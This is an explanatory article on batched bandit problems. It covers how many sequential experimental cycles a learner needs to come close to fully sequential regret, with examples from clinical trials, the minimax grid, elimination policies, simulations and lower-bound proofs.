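# Batched bandits and the minimum number of sequential experimental cycles

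## What is a batched experiment, and what counts as one cycle?

A batched experiment runs many trials in parallel and gives results only when the whole batch has finished. Clinical trials work this way because doctors cannot wait to see how one patient fares before they treat the next. Many experiments in marketing, crowdsourcing and computer simulation are also batched. The theory of batched bandits measures how much an experimenter loses by learning from a few large batches instead of after every trial.

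Between April and December 2010, the Project AWARE trial enrolled 5,012 patients at nine American clinics for sexually transmitted infections. Every patient took a rapid HIV test, and a randomly chosen group also had a short counselling session on reducing risk. The outcome was whether a patient caught a new infection over the next six months. Columbia Mailman School's *Counseling at Time of HIV Testing Does Not Result in Reduced STIs* reports that the counselling did not help. If the investigators had waited for each patient's outcome before choosing what to offer the next one, the 5,012 waits of six months each would have taken about 2,500 years.

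There is a middle course: treat a group, wait six months, use the results to decide how to treat a larger group, and repeat. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2016), in *Batched Bandit Problems*, used this same trial as an illustration. With the batch sizes they recommend, it would take a year and a half. With UCB2, a standard algorithm that revises its choices more often, it could need as many as 56 batches and so 28 years. (Both figures charge six months to every batch and nothing for recruiting patients.)

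### The bandit model

The name "bandit" comes from the slot machine, or one-armed bandit. A gambler faces several machines with different average payouts and can find out which is best only by playing them. In the general model there are K arms, which may be treatments, designs or settings. Each use of an arm is a trial and returns one noisy result. Results are independent of one another, and those of arm i vary around a fixed mean μᵢ. The learner, meaning whoever or whatever picks the arms, does not know the means. The highest mean is μ*. The gap of arm i, Δᵢ = μ* − μᵢ, is the average amount lost by using that arm once instead of the best one.

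The learner has T trials in all, and T is the horizon. If Aₜ is the arm it picks at trial t, its regret is

$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(\mu^*-\mu_{A_t}\right).$$

The sum uses the arms' means rather than the observed results, so good or bad luck with the best arm leaves it unchanged. The learner's choices still depend on chance, through the results it has seen, so the theorems concern the expected value of this sum. With two arms, the expected regret is the gap between their means times the expected number of trials spent on the worse arm. If one treatment cures 60% of patients and the other 50%, the gap is 0.1, and a study that splits 1,000 patients evenly has a regret of 50, meaning 50 fewer cures on average than if everyone had received the better treatment.

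The horizon should cover every trial to which the choice applies, which can be many more than the trials in the study. Taken alone, Project AWARE had a horizon of 5,012. If a health service plans to treat another million patients according to the findings, the horizon, including the study, is just over a million.

The model assumes that today's choice does not alter tomorrow's arms and that no arm improves with practice. The proofs also assume that the noise in the results has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with a known spread. Any outcome confined to a fixed range, such as cured or not cured, meets this condition. Regret is the right measure only when bad results during the experiment matter in themselves, as they do for patients. An engineer who only wants to identify the best design at the end has a different goal, called pure exploration, which needs its own theorems.

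### Batches, grids and cycles

A learner with M batches divides its T trials at the counts t₁ < t₂ < … < t_M = T, which are called the grid. With 10,000 trials and three batches, for example, the batches might end at trials 200, 2,000 and 10,000. The defining rule is that when the learner picks an arm for a trial in batch j, it may use only results from earlier batches. Within a batch, it may use several arms in any proportions or choose among them at random.

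In *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2019) distinguish two kinds of grid. With a static grid, the learner fixes the end of every batch before the first trial. With an adaptive grid, the learner chooses the end of each batch when the previous one is over, using the results so far. In the example above, a learner that sees a large difference after 200 trials could end its second batch at trial 600 instead of 2,000. Once a batch has begun, its length is fixed, so if a trial protocol lets someone check the data halfway through a batch, that batch counts as two.

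With M = 1, the learner must plan all T trials before it sees any result. If it has no information about which of two arms is better, its best worst-case strategy is to split the trials evenly, which gives a regret of ΔT/2 that grows linearly with T. At the other extreme, M = T, each batch holds one trial and the learner is fully sequential, which is the standard setting in most bandit theory.

Here, a cycle means running one batch and analysing its results before choosing the next. A policy with M batches therefore completes M − 1 cycles before its final batch. The results of the final batch arrive when no trials remain, so they cannot improve any choice. Perchet and colleagues conclude that exploring in this batch is pointless, and their policies assign all of it to the arm that looks best by then. Two batches give one cycle, an experiment whose result is used in the second batch. Three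 batches give two cycles, as in a common informal pattern in medicine where a pilot study and a full trial come before treatment of the wider population.

A set of trials is one batch if the learner chose all of them before seeing any of their results, whatever the protocol calls them. This matters in practice because many clinical trials keep recruiting while they wait for outcomes. *Impact of Endpoint Delay on the Efficiency of Multi Arm Multi Stage Trials* (Mukherjee and Wason, 2025) works through a design with three treatments, a control group and four planned stages. Each stage assigns 50 patients to each remaining arm, for a maximum of 800 patients. About 33 patients join per month, and each outcome takes a year to observe. The first stage enrolls its 200 patients in six months. By the time their outcomes are in, another 400 patients have joined.

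In this example, the first analysis leads to a final decision on two of the three treatments. The rest of the trial needs no more than 300 further patients, so recruitment stops at 600. If outcomes had been immediate, 400 would have been enough. The trial was planned with four stages, but all 600 patients were treated before any analysis, so they form a single batch under the bandit definition. Mukherjee and Wason find that such designs typically lose more than half of their expected saving in patients once the outcome delay exceeds a third of the recruitment period. The number of planned interim analyses can therefore be much higher than the number of times a study's results can affect how it proceeds.

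### What continuous feedback achieves

We judge a learner with few batches by comparing it with the best that a learner with unlimited batches can do. The two standard measures are minimax regret and instance-dependent regret. Minimax regret is the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve, where a policy's worst case is the set of arms on which its regret is highest. Instance-dependent regret is a formula in the actual gaps between arms, so it is lower on easy problems, where the best arm is far better than the others.

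For a fully sequential learner with K arms and T trials, the minimax regret grows as √(KT). This is because T trials spread over K arms cannot reliably reveal a gap smaller than about √(K/T), and a learner that misses a gap of that size throughout loses T × √(K/T) = √(KT). The loss per trial shrinks towards zero as T grows.

The instance-dependent regret for two arms with gap Δ is about log(TΔ²)/Δ, because the learner has to use the worse arm roughly log(TΔ²)/Δ² times before it can safely drop it, and each use adds Δ to the regret. With more arms, the regret is the sum of one such term for each suboptimal arm.

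An example with two arms and T = 10,000 trials shows how the two measures are related. Ignoring constant factors, the regret is about 16 at a gap of 0.5, 46 at 0.1 and 100 at 0.01. It falls to 10 at a gap of 0.001, because even a learner that always used the wrong arm would lose only 0.001 per trial. The hardest problems have a gap near 1/√T, which is too small to detect quickly but large enough to matter. The regret there is about √T, or 100 in this case, which is the minimax rate for two arms.

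### How few batches are enough?

All of these rates assume a learner that can revise its plan up to T times. The central question about batched experiments is how many sequential cycles a learner needs to do about as well, even when each cycle can hold any number of trials. The model does not penalize large batches. An experimenter with a thousand laboratories can finish a large batch as quickly as a small one, but must still wait for the first batch's results before using them to plan the second. The number of cycles is therefore a separate constraint from the number of trials, and more equipment or staff does not obviously reduce it.

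Bandit researchers had medical uses in mind from early on, but they were slow to take up this question. In 1933, William Thompson wrote about using evidence from two samples to choose between two treatments. Later work usually assumed that responses arrive without delay. In *The Application of Two-Armed Bandit Strategies to Clinical Trials*, the statistician Donald Berry supposed that doctors treat patients one at a time and know each response before treating the next, though he noted that one could modify the approach for delayed responses. In *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials* (2025), Berry recalls that he regarded bandits as ideal models for clinical trials, but that clinical researchers strongly disagreed.

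A separate line of work began with two-batch designs. Paul Somerville in 1954 and Rita Maurice in 1957 studied designs that try both treatments equally in the first batch, then give everyone else the one that did better. For normally distributed outcomes, the worst-case regret of the best such design is of order T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is about 10,000 over a million trials, compared with 1,000 for a fully sequential learner. In 1963 and 1965, Theodore Colton took a Bayesian approach to the problem, starting from explicit prior beliefs about the treatments. Most of the studies that followed his used two or three batches and typically recommended a first batch of about √T patients. Statisticians who designed trials with more interim analyses mostly made the batches equal in size and cared more about valid inference than about regret.

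A much better answer appeared in an appendix to *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013). The paper is mainly about an adversary that sets the losses and adds a penalty whenever the learner changes arms. Against such an adversary, a learner that sees only the losses of the arms it picks cannot keep its regret below the order of T^(2/3). The appendix treats the easier case in which every arm has a fixed distribution of losses, as in the stochastic bandit. In that case, about log log T changes of arm are enough for a regret of order √(T log log log T), which is very close to √T for any practical horizon.

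The policy of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues runs in stages of √T trials, then T^(3/4), then T^(7/8), and so on. Each stage uses every surviving arm equally often, then discards the arms whose averages were clearly worse. Each stage is a batch because the policy uses results only between stages, although the paper counted switches rather than batches. The idea came from earlier work on learning to set reserve prices in auctions.

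The function log log T, the logarithm of the logarithm of T, grows very slowly. Squaring T doubles log T, which adds only a constant to log log T (exactly 1 in base 2). Squaring the number of trials therefore adds about one cycle. Going from 10,000 trials to 100 million adds about one cycle, and going from there to 10 quadrillion adds about one more.

In 2016, Perchet and colleagues made batching their main subject. They asked what a learner can achieve with each number of batches, M, and not only how many it needs in the long run, because M may be 2, 3 or 4 in clinical practice. For two arms, they worked out where the batches should end and proved that no other policy with the same number of batches does much better in the worst case. In 2019, Gao and colleagues extended the analysis to any number of arms and to adaptive grids.

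Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* that policies with about log log T batches need ample memory, because the learner carries detailed statistics on the arms from one batch to the next. A laboratory that keeps proper records easily has enough memory, but an automated system choosing among a very large number of arms may not.

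## How can four or five cycles do nearly as well as continuous feedback?

A learner that knew the gap between two arms would need only one cycle. It would split its first batch evenly, make that batch just long enough to tell the arms apart, and use the better arm from then on. Perchet and colleagues note that this plan's regret is of the same order as that of the best fully sequential policy. However, the right length for the first batch depends heavily on the gap. With a million trials in total, and ignoring constants, it is about 50 trials for a gap of 0.5 and about 46,000 for a gap of 0.01. If the learner plans for a gap of 0.01 but the gap is actually 0.5, its first batch adds about 11,500 to its regret. If it instead uses the 50-trial batch when the gap is 0.01, it has little better than even odds of picking the right arm for the remaining trials.

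With more cycles, the learner can start with a short batch, which detects large gaps between arms with few samples, and run longer batches only while the arms still look alike. The remaining choice is how much longer to make each batch than the one before.

### Two arms: explore, test, commit

Perchet and colleagues call their policy for two arms explore-then-commit. It begins by using both arms equally often. After each batch it compares their averages, and if one arm is clearly ahead, it uses that arm for all the remaining trials. Otherwise it splits the next batch evenly. If neither arm is clearly ahead when only the last batch remains, the policy gives that whole batch to the arm with the higher average.

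"Clearly ahead" has an exact meaning. Suppose each arm has had s trials and the results have a standard deviation of at most 1. The policy then commits if the two averages differ by more than

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\log(T/s)}{s}}.$$

Suppose a million patients are treated in four batches that end near patients 1,600, 63,000, 398,000 and 1,000,000. If the outcome is cured or not cured, its standard deviation is at most one half, so the required difference is half the formula's value. The policy commits after the first batch only if the cure rates differ by at least about 27 percentage points. After the second batch, a difference of 3 points is enough. After the third, the policy chooses the treatment with the higher cure rate, however small the difference.

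The test requires strong evidence at first because committing to the wrong arm near the start loses almost ΔT. It therefore keeps the probability of a wrong commitment below a small multiple of t/T, where t is the first analysis at which it can reliably detect the gap. The expected loss from such mistakes is then of order Δt, which is no worse than the loss from trying both arms up to that point. Before the last batch, the policy can choose the leader without this test, because exploring no longer helps and the leader is likely to be the wrong choice only if the gap is small.

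Committing permanently to one arm seems to increase worst-case regret only modestly. *Two-Armed Bandit Problem, Data Processing, and Parallel Version of the Mirror Descent* (Kolnogorov, Nazin and Shiyan, 2017) describes a rule that Walter Vogel analysed in 1960. The rule alternates between the arms, checks the totals continuously, and commits permanently to the leading arm once the totals differ by about 0.584√T (for results with a standard deviation of 1). Its worst-case regret over a long horizon is at most about 0.752√T, compared with about 0.637√T for the best possible policy, which can switch arms at any time. Permanent commitment therefore adds at most about 18% to the worst case, provided the learner can choose when to commit. A batched learner can commit only at the end of a batch, so it matters a great deal where the batches end.

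### Where the batches should end

Suppose the learner is still using both arms after t trials. A gap much larger than 1/√t would have shown itself by then, so the gap is probably no more than about 1/√t. Now let the next batch end at trial a√t, for some number a. Even if the learner used the worse arm in every trial up to that point, it would lose at most about

$$a\sqrt{t}\times\frac{1}{\sqrt{t}}=a.$$

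The longer the arms have performed about equally, the less reward each further trial of the worse one can lose, and the longer the next batch can safely be. Che and Namkoong (2023), in *Adaptive Experimentation at Scale*, use the same scale to decide when adaptive experiments are worth running. If the gap between the arms is much larger than 1/√n, a single batch of n trials is enough to find the best one.

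No earlier results limit the gap in the first batch. If the gap could be as large as 1, a first batch of a trials costs at most a. The last batch has to end at T. Writing u₁, u₂ and so on for the ends of the batches, these conditions are

$$u_1=a,\qquad u_m=a\sqrt{u_{m-1}},\qquad u_M=T.$$

The second batch ends at a × a^(1/2) = a^(3/2), the third at a × a^(3/4) = a^(7/4), and the m-th at a raised to the power 2 − 2^(1−m). Setting the last of these equal to T gives

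$$a=T^{\frac{1}{2-2^{1-M}}}.$$

This is the minimax grid, and a is also the order of the policy's worst-case regret.

For a million trials and three batches, a is about 2,700, and the batches end near trials 2,700, 139,000 and 1,000,000. These endpoints balance three possible losses. With a gap of 1, the learner could lose 2,700 in the first batch before detecting the gap. A gap of 0.019 is just small enough to go undetected at the first analysis, and the learner could lose 2,700 over 139,000 trials. A gap of 0.0027 could go undetected at the second analysis as well. The learner might then choose the wrong arm for the rest of the million trials and again lose about 2,700. Moving the end of a batch to reduce one of these losses increases another.

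*Batched Nonparametric Bandits via k-Nearest Neighbor UCB* (2025) applies the same principle, that no single batch should account for most of the regret, to a more complicated model. Equal batches violate this principle badly. With three, the first would contain 333,000 trials, and a gap of 1 would cause a regret of about 167,000 before the learner had looked at any data.

The rule also explains the stage lengths in the 2013 policy of Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, which follow the same recursion with a = √T. The lengths approach T without reaching it, so the policy adds stages until their total covers the horizon, which takes five stages for a million trials. The later papers fix the number of batches first, then raise a just far enough above √T for the last batch to end at trial T.

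Batches on the minimax grid grow much faster than those in textbook schedules. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) presents a version of successive elimination in which each surviving arm gets four times as many trials in each round as in the one before, which halves the smallest gap the learner can detect. A million trials take about nine such rounds. When the minimax grid splits the same million trials into four batches, the second batch is nearly 40 times as long as the first. The textbook schedule does better when the gap is large, but it takes more cycles.

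### How close the regret comes to √T

Dividing a by √T, the fully sequential rate for two arms, gives the price of having only M batches:

$$\frac{a}{\sqrt{T}}=T^{\frac{1}{2(2^M-1)}}.$$

The excess factor falls very quickly as the number of batches grows, because that number appears as an exponent within an exponent. The following table gives the factor for three horizons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

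| Batches (M) | Cycles before the last batch | Ends of the batches for a million trials | Excess factor, 10⁶ trials | Excess factor, 10¹² trials | Excess factor, 10²⁴ trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 10¹² |
| 2 | 1 | 10,000; 1,000,000 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 2 | 2,700; 139,000; 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 7.2 | 52 |
| 4 | 3 | 1,600; 63,000; 398,000; 1,000,000 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 6.3 |
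| 5 | 4 | 1,250; 44,000; 263,000; 640,000; 1,000,000 | 1.25 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 5 | 1,100; 37,000; 215,000; 518,000; 803,000; 1,000,000 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.6 |

The first cycle brings most of the improvement. For a million trials, it cuts regret from 1,000 times the fully sequential rate to 10 times, and the second cuts it to 2.7 times. By the fifth batch, regret is within 25% of the fully sequential rate, so a hundred more analyses could reduce it by at most a fifth.

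Each extra batch reduces the factor to less than its square root, which more than offsets the effect of squaring the horizon. To keep the factor no higher than two, a learner needs four batches for 10⁶ trials, five for 10¹² and six for 10²⁴, which correspond to three, four and five cycles. Four batches are enough for up to about a billion trials, and five for up to about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. For any long horizon, log₂ log₂ T batches keep the factor near 1.4. This is the log log T in the theorems, and it equals 4.3 for a million trials.

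### More than two arms

With many arms, the learner can discard the bad ones along the way instead of waiting for a single winner. Gao and colleagues call their policy batched successive elimination, or BaSE. All K arms start as candidates. In every batch except the last, each remaining candidate gets the same number of trials. After the batch, the policy drops any arm whose average is below the leader's by at least

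$$\sqrt{\frac{\gamma\log(TK)}{\tau}},$$

where τ is the number of trials that each remaining arm has had so far and γ sets how cautious the test is. The last batch goes entirely to the surviving arm with the highest average.

The ends of the batches stay fixed when arms drop out, so each remaining arm gets a larger share of the trials. With ten arms, a million trials and four batches, the first batch gives each arm about 160 trials. If seven arms then drop out, the second batch gives each of the other three about 20,000.

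The same grid works for any number of arms. After t trials spread over K arms, each surviving arm has had at least t/K trials, so its gap is at most about √(K/t). Another a√t trials of that arm add at most about a√K to the regret. The fully sequential rate, √(KT), contains the same √K, so the excess factors in the table do not depend on the number of arms. However, the proof adds a factor of log K, because the arms that leave late take up large shares of their batches. The second-last arm to survive may have used half of its final batch, the one before it a third, and so on, and these fractions add up to roughly log K.

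Fixing when each batch ends works less well when a few arms are close to the best and the rest are far worse. In *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2021), Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues instead fix the number of trials per surviving arm, so batches shrink as arms drop out. Their regret bound adds a separate term for each arm based on its own gap, whereas Gao and colleagues' bound treats every arm as if it had the smallest gap and can be up to K times as large.

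BaSE also has to store an average for every remaining arm. Huang and colleagues show that a learner that can carry only W bits from one batch to the next needs at least on the order of K/W batches to keep its regret near √(KT). They also give a policy that needs about that many, up to logarithmic factors. With a million arms and 10,000 bits, the minimum is on the order of 100 batches.

Both explore-then-commit and BaSE require the learner to know the horizon T, because every batch end depends on it. Often nobody knows how many people will receive a treatment. *Batched Thompson Sampling* (Kalkanlı and Özgür, 2021) removes this requirement. Thompson sampling picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far, and the batched version updates those probabilities only between batches. Its worst-case regret is of order √(T log T). It uses at most order log T batches,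 and order log log T on average for any fixed set of arms. If the horizon is known, *Batched Thompson Sampling for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) combines the method with the minimax grid and gets the same regret for two arms with at most log log T batches. This policy does not reserve a final batch for the leading arm, so the low number of batches seems to come more from how the analyses are spaced than from the rule for choosing arms.

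### Constants and simulations

The table compares only powers of T, and the constants and logarithms it omits are not small. The derivation assumed that 1,600 trials reveal a gap of about 1/√1,600, or 0.025. The test in explore-then-commit requires a difference of 0.54 after that many trials, about twenty times as much, because its result has to be almost certainly correct. The guarantee for BaSE multiplies the regret by log K × √log(KT) and by a constant that Gao and colleagues do not specify. With two arms and a million trials, √log(KT) alone is 3.8, while going from three batches to five divides the excess factor by only 2.1.

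The theorem of Perchet and colleagues also requires that 2^M be at most log(2T)/6, so it covers two batches only for horizons above 13 billion trials, and four batches only above 10⁴¹. The condition is there to make the algebra work, and the policy may still work on shorter horizons. But because of this condition, the proofs establish how regret grows, not how well five batches do with 20,000 patients.

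Kolnogorov (2017), in *Batch Data Processing and Gaussian Two-Armed Bandit*, numerically computed the lowest possible worst-case regret for two arms with normally distributed results. With a standard deviation of 1, it is about 0.637√T for a fully sequential learner, or 637 over a million trials. With 50 equal batches, each using a single arm, it is only about 2% higher. These figures hold for gaps of order 1/√T. If the gap is large, equal batches do much worse, because the learner must try each arm for a whole batch before it can compare them. Over a million trials, a gap of 0.5 would add 10,000 to the regret in the first two batches. Kolnogorov's remedy is to make the early batches smaller, as the minimax grid does.

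For a handful of batches, the best evidence comes from simulations. Perchet and colleagues compared explore-then-commit with UCB2, the standard algorithm that would have taken 56 batches in their HIV example. They simulated two arms, with means of 0.5 and 0.6, and drew the results from four distributions: Gaussian, Bernoulli (success or failure), Poisson (counts) and Student's t, which produces extreme values more often than a Gaussian. They repeated each simulation 100 times for each of many horizons. They ran explore-then-commit in five batches, using the minimax grid, equal batches and a geometric grid, in which each batch end is a fixed multiple of the one before.

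The minimax grid had the lowest regret of the three. With Gaussian results and between 10,000 and 40,000 trials, it also beat UCB2, which used roughly 50 batches. Across all the experiments, though, UCB2 generally had lower regret than the batched policies with Gaussian, Bernoulli and Poisson results, so its extra batches helped somewhat. With Student's t results, the batched policies were significantly better. UCB2 relies on light tails, so a few extreme values can mislead it, whereas the average of a large batch is much closer to normal than the individual results are.

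Equal batches showed the weakness the theory predicts. Once the horizon was long enough, the policy usually committed after the first batch, but that batch was always a fifth of all trials. Half of its trials went to the worse arm at a loss of 0.1 each, which averages 0.01 per trial over the whole horizon, whatever its length.

These simulations used only one gap, 0.1, which is three to six times the worst gap for a fully sequential learner. Kolnogorov's calculation puts that worst gap at about 3.14/√T, or between 0.016 and 0.031 for the horizons at which five batches beat UCB2. The simulations are good evidence that five well-placed batches can compete with a standard algorithm on a realistic problem, but they do not test the worst case that the theorems describe.

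Gao and colleagues ran a similar test of BaSE over 50,000 trials, using three arms with means of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. Their benchmark was UCB1, a fully sequential algorithm that always picks the arm with the highest plausible mean. The minimax grid again typically gave the lowest regret of the three grids, and four batches were enough to come close to UCB1. This is consistent with the formula, which gives an excess factor of about 1.4 for four batches at this horizon.

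They also found that BaSE had lower regret than explore-then-commit with only two arms. The policies then follow almost the same steps, so the difference probably comes from their tests for dropping an arm. Gao and colleagues set the caution parameter γ to 1 in their simulations, although their proof needs at least 12. With 500 trials on each arm, BaSE then drops an arm that is 0.15 behind, while explore-then-commit as published requires a difference of 0.54. Tests far less cautious than the proofs require worked better in the simulations, at least for this gap.

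## Why can no learner manage with fewer cycles?

Better tests and better-placed batches lower regret, but only down to a floor. Perchet and colleagues prove that with two arms and M batches, every policy has a worst-case regret of at least the order of

$$T^{\frac{1}{2-2^{1-M}}}.$$

The minimax grid matches the lower bound's power of T, so no other way of spacing the batches or choosing the arms can improve on it by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The proof of the lower bound compares two situations the learner cannot yet tell apart.

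### Two worlds that look alike

In world A, the results of arm 1 average Δ and those of arm 2 average 0. In world B, the two averages are swapped. In both worlds, the results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The learner may know all of this, including the value of Δ, but it does not know which world it is in.

The expected result of either arm differs by Δ between the two worlds, so every trial provides some evidence about which world is the true one. Statisticians measure this evidence with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of how many times more probable the results are in the true world than in the other. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means Δ apart, it equals Δ²/2. This adds up over trials, so after t trials the divergence is tΔ²/2. The choice of arms does not speed this up, because both arms are equally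 informative.

Now take any rule that guesses the world from the first t results. A standard inequality states that its probability of error in world A plus its probability of error in world B is at least

$$\tfrac12\,e^{-t\Delta^2/2}.$$

The average of the two error probabilities is therefore at least a quarter of the exponential. With a gap of 0.01 and 10,000 results, the exponent is −0.5, so no rule can have an average error below 15%.

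Every choice of arm is in effect a guess about which world the learner is in. A learner that uses arm 2 is guessing world B, and if it is in world A, it loses Δ on that trial.

### From one choice to the whole schedule

Suppose that one batch ends at trial t_k and the next at trial t_{k+1}. For every trial up to t_{k+1}, the learner picks an arm after seeing at most t_k results, because the results of the current batch arrive too late to help. Averaged over the two worlds, it loses at least (Δ/4)e^(−t_kΔ²/2) on each of these trials. The worse of the two worlds is at least as bad as the average, so the worst-case regret R satisfies

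$$R\;\ge\;\frac{\Delta\,t_{k+1}}{4}\,e^{-t_k\Delta^2/2}.$$

This holds for any gap. Setting Δ = 1/√t_k makes the exponent −1/2 and gives

$$R\;\ge\;\frac{t_{k+1}}{4\sqrt{e}\,\sqrt{t_k}}.$$

In the first batch the learner has no results at all, so the exponential equals 1, and a gap of 1 gives R ≥ t₁/4. (In their appendix, Perchet and colleagues write the general bound as a sum over batches that uses each batch's endpoint where its length belongs, so it counts early trials more than once. The theorem needs only one term at a time, and each single term is sound.)

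These inequalities apply to all the batches at once. A learner that wants to keep its worst-case regret down to R must therefore choose a schedule with

$$t_1\le 4R,\qquad t_{k+1}\le 4\sqrt{e}\,R\,\sqrt{t_k},\qquad t_M=T.$$

Apart from the constants, this is the recursion that generates the minimax grid, with R in place of a. The last batch therefore ends by about R^(2−2^(1−M)). It has to reach T, so R must be at least of order T^(1/(2−2^(1−M))).

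### What the proof assumes, and what "worst case" leaves open

The lower bound on the number of cycles holds for any algorithm, even one that makes random choices or has unlimited computing time between batches. It comes from the overlap between the distributions of data in world A and world B. If a set of results is about as probable in one world as in the other, no analysis of those results can reliably tell which world produced them.

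The minimum number of cycles assumes that the learner does not know the gap when it sets its schedule. Every schedule works badly for some gap, so evidence from outside the trials about the likely gap can lower the minimum. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) applies the same reasoning to a model in which the best arm depends on the characteristics of each case. In that model, a learner that does not know how hard its problem is must place its batches badly for at least one level of difficulty.

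A two-batch plan can lose far more at some gaps than at others. Suppose the learner splits its first 7,800 trials evenly between the arms, then uses the leader for the rest of a million trials. With a gap of 1, it loses 3,900 in the first batch. With a gap of 0.017, it picks the wrong arm nearly a quarter of the time and again loses about 3,900. With a gap of 0.1, it loses only about 390, because 7,800 trials are almost always enough to identify the better arm. With a gap of 0.001, it loses about 480, because even the wrong arm loses only 0.001 per trial. The theorem proves that every two-batch plan has at least one bad gap, but not that such gaps are common or that a particular experiment will have one.

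The worst case also covers only arms whose averages stay the same throughout. Esfandiari and colleagues prove that if an adversary can change the results over time, the regret is at least of order T/M, so a few batches are no longer enough.

### More than two arms

Gao and colleagues extend the lower bound to K arms by comparing K worlds. Arm 1 has an average reward of Δ in every world. In world 1, all other arms have an average of 0, so arm 1 is the best. In each remaining world, a different arm has an average of 2Δ and is the best. Choosing a wrong arm lowers the average reward by at least Δ in every world.

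Only trials of arm 5 can distinguish world 5 from world 1, and likewise for the other arms. The learner has to spread its t trials over K − 1 possible challengers, so a typical challenger gets at most t/(K − 1) of them. The average probability of error is then at least

$$\tfrac14\exp\!\left(-\frac{2t\Delta^2}{K-1}\right).$$

With more arms, larger gaps can stay hidden for longer. A gap of about √(K/t) can escape detection after t trials, where two arms would allow only about 1/√t. The rest of the proof runs as before, and for any static grid the worst-case regret is at least of the order of

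$$\sqrt{K}\;T^{\frac{1}{2-2^{1-M}}}.$$

The fully sequential rate has the same factor of √K, so the number of batches needed to match it depends on the horizon, not the number of arms. Comparing a thousand designs takes larger batches than comparing two, but not more batches, provided the learner can remember its results.

The theorem allows gaps as large as √K, or ten standard deviations with 100 arms. Few real experiments compare options that differ so much. If no gap exceeds 1, the same argument gives the same power of T but a lower power of K. With two batches, for example, the lower bound grows as K^(1/3) rather than K^(1/2).

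### Choosing the batch ends along the way

So far the learner has fixed its schedule in advance. With an adaptive grid, it chooses when each batch ends after seeing the results of earlier batches, which might let it manage with fewer. Adapting can't help with only two batches, because the learner sets the end of the first before it has any results, and the second always ends at T. With three or more, the learner can use results to choose where a later batch ends, and the earlier proof no longer works. That proof picks the worst gap for a given schedule, but an adaptive schedule depends on the results, which in turn depend on the gap.

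Gao and colleagues get round this by comparing the learner's schedule with fixed reference points, which are the batch ends of the minimax grid. With three batches and a million trials, at least one of these things must happen, however the learner chooses its batches:

- the first batch runs to trial 2,700 or beyond;
- the second batch starts before trial 2,700 and runs to trial 139,000 or beyond;
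- the third batch starts before trial 139,000 and runs to the end.

Each of these mistakes causes large regret in a particular set of worlds. The gaps in those worlds are so small that results before the long batch look nearly the same whether or not such a gap exists, so the learner cannot reliably save its long batches for the worlds where they do no harm. Gao and colleagues show that at least one of the M possible mistakes has a probability of at least 1/(2M) in the worlds where it causes large regret.

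This gives roughly the floor for static grids divided by M². One factor of M comes from the probability 1/(2M), and the other from the gaps, which the proof shrinks by a factor proportional to M so that the worlds stay hard to tell apart. An adaptive grid can therefore reduce worst-case regret by at most a factor of about M², ignoring constants and logarithms, and the true gain may be much smaller.

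For long horizons, M² makes no difference to the count. Suppose a learner uses only half of log₂ log₂ T batches. Its regret then exceeds the fully sequential rate by a factor of about

$$2^{\frac12\sqrt{\log_2 T}},$$

which eventually outgrows any power of log T, and so outgrows M² too. Gao and colleagues conclude that a learner needs on the order of log log T batches even when it chooses their ends along the way. For short horizons, M² matters a great deal. With three batches it equals 9, while the static theorem puts the excess factor for a million trials at only 2.7. At that size, the adaptive theorem does not exclude three batches.

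Gao and colleagues left open whether a finer argument could remove the M². Later bounds for related problems have similar factors. *Batched Kernelized Bandits* (Ma, Chen and Scarlett, 2026) treats arms that are points in a continuous space, such as combinations of temperature and concentration, where similar settings give similar results. A function called a kernel describes how smoothly the results vary. The paper's lower bound on regret for adaptive batches is weaker by a factor of M² for very smooth functions and by a power of M between 1 and 2 for rougher ones. In this model, about log log T batches are enough to come close to the fully sequential rate, so this factor is at most a small power of log log T. The paper concludes that adaptive batches have essentially the same worst-case regret as fixed ones.

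Ma and colleagues also find that rougher functions, which are harder to optimize, need fewer batches, in some cases half of log₂ log₂ T. A learner facing a rough function needs large batches to learn anything, and the fully sequential learner it has to match also does worse. The minimum number of cycles is relative to what continuous feedback could achieve on the same problem, so a low minimum does not mean that the problem is easy.

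Lyu and Huang (2026), in *Memory–Batch Trade-offs in Lipschitz Bandits*, study a similar continuous model but also limit the learner's memory. With unlimited memory, their lower bound on regret again has a factor of 1/M² and applies to adaptive batches, and fixed batches match it up to logarithmic factors. But when the learner can keep only one bit, its worst-case regret grows in proportion to T with fixed batch ends, however many batches it has, whereas with adaptive ends the regret falls as the number of batches rises. Adaptive ends provide extra memory because the learner can make a batch longer or shorter depending on what it has found, then later work out the finding from the trial number.

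Memory limits also set a minimum number of batches, but the argument counts the bits carried between batches rather than the evidence within the data, which the two-world argument counts. In the hard cases that Huang and colleagues construct, half the arms have an average reward of 1/2 and the other half an average of 0. The learner has to try every good arm many times, since any of them might be slightly better than the rest, but trying the bad arms as often would lose too much reward. By the end, its pattern of trials therefore reveals which arms are good, which takes on the order of K bits of information. The learner can pass on only W bits at a time, so it needs the K/W batches mentioned earlier.

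A review board, data provider or other outside party often decides when each batch ends. Qiao and Wu (2026), in *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, measure how hard an imposed schedule is by α, the largest ratio of a batch's length to the number of trials before it. They give a policy with regret of about √(αKT), up to logarithmic factors, and show that for some schedules no policy does much better. If no batch is much longer than all earlier batches combined, the learner loses little compared with continuous feedback.

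A schedule with many batches can have a higher worst-case regret than one with a single analysis if its analyses all come too early. Suppose a learner may revise its choices after each of the first 1,000 trials, then must commit to a plan for the other 999,000. By the two-world inequality, its worst-case regret is at least 4,800. The plan with a single analysis after 7,800 trials has a worst-case regret of at most about 3,900.

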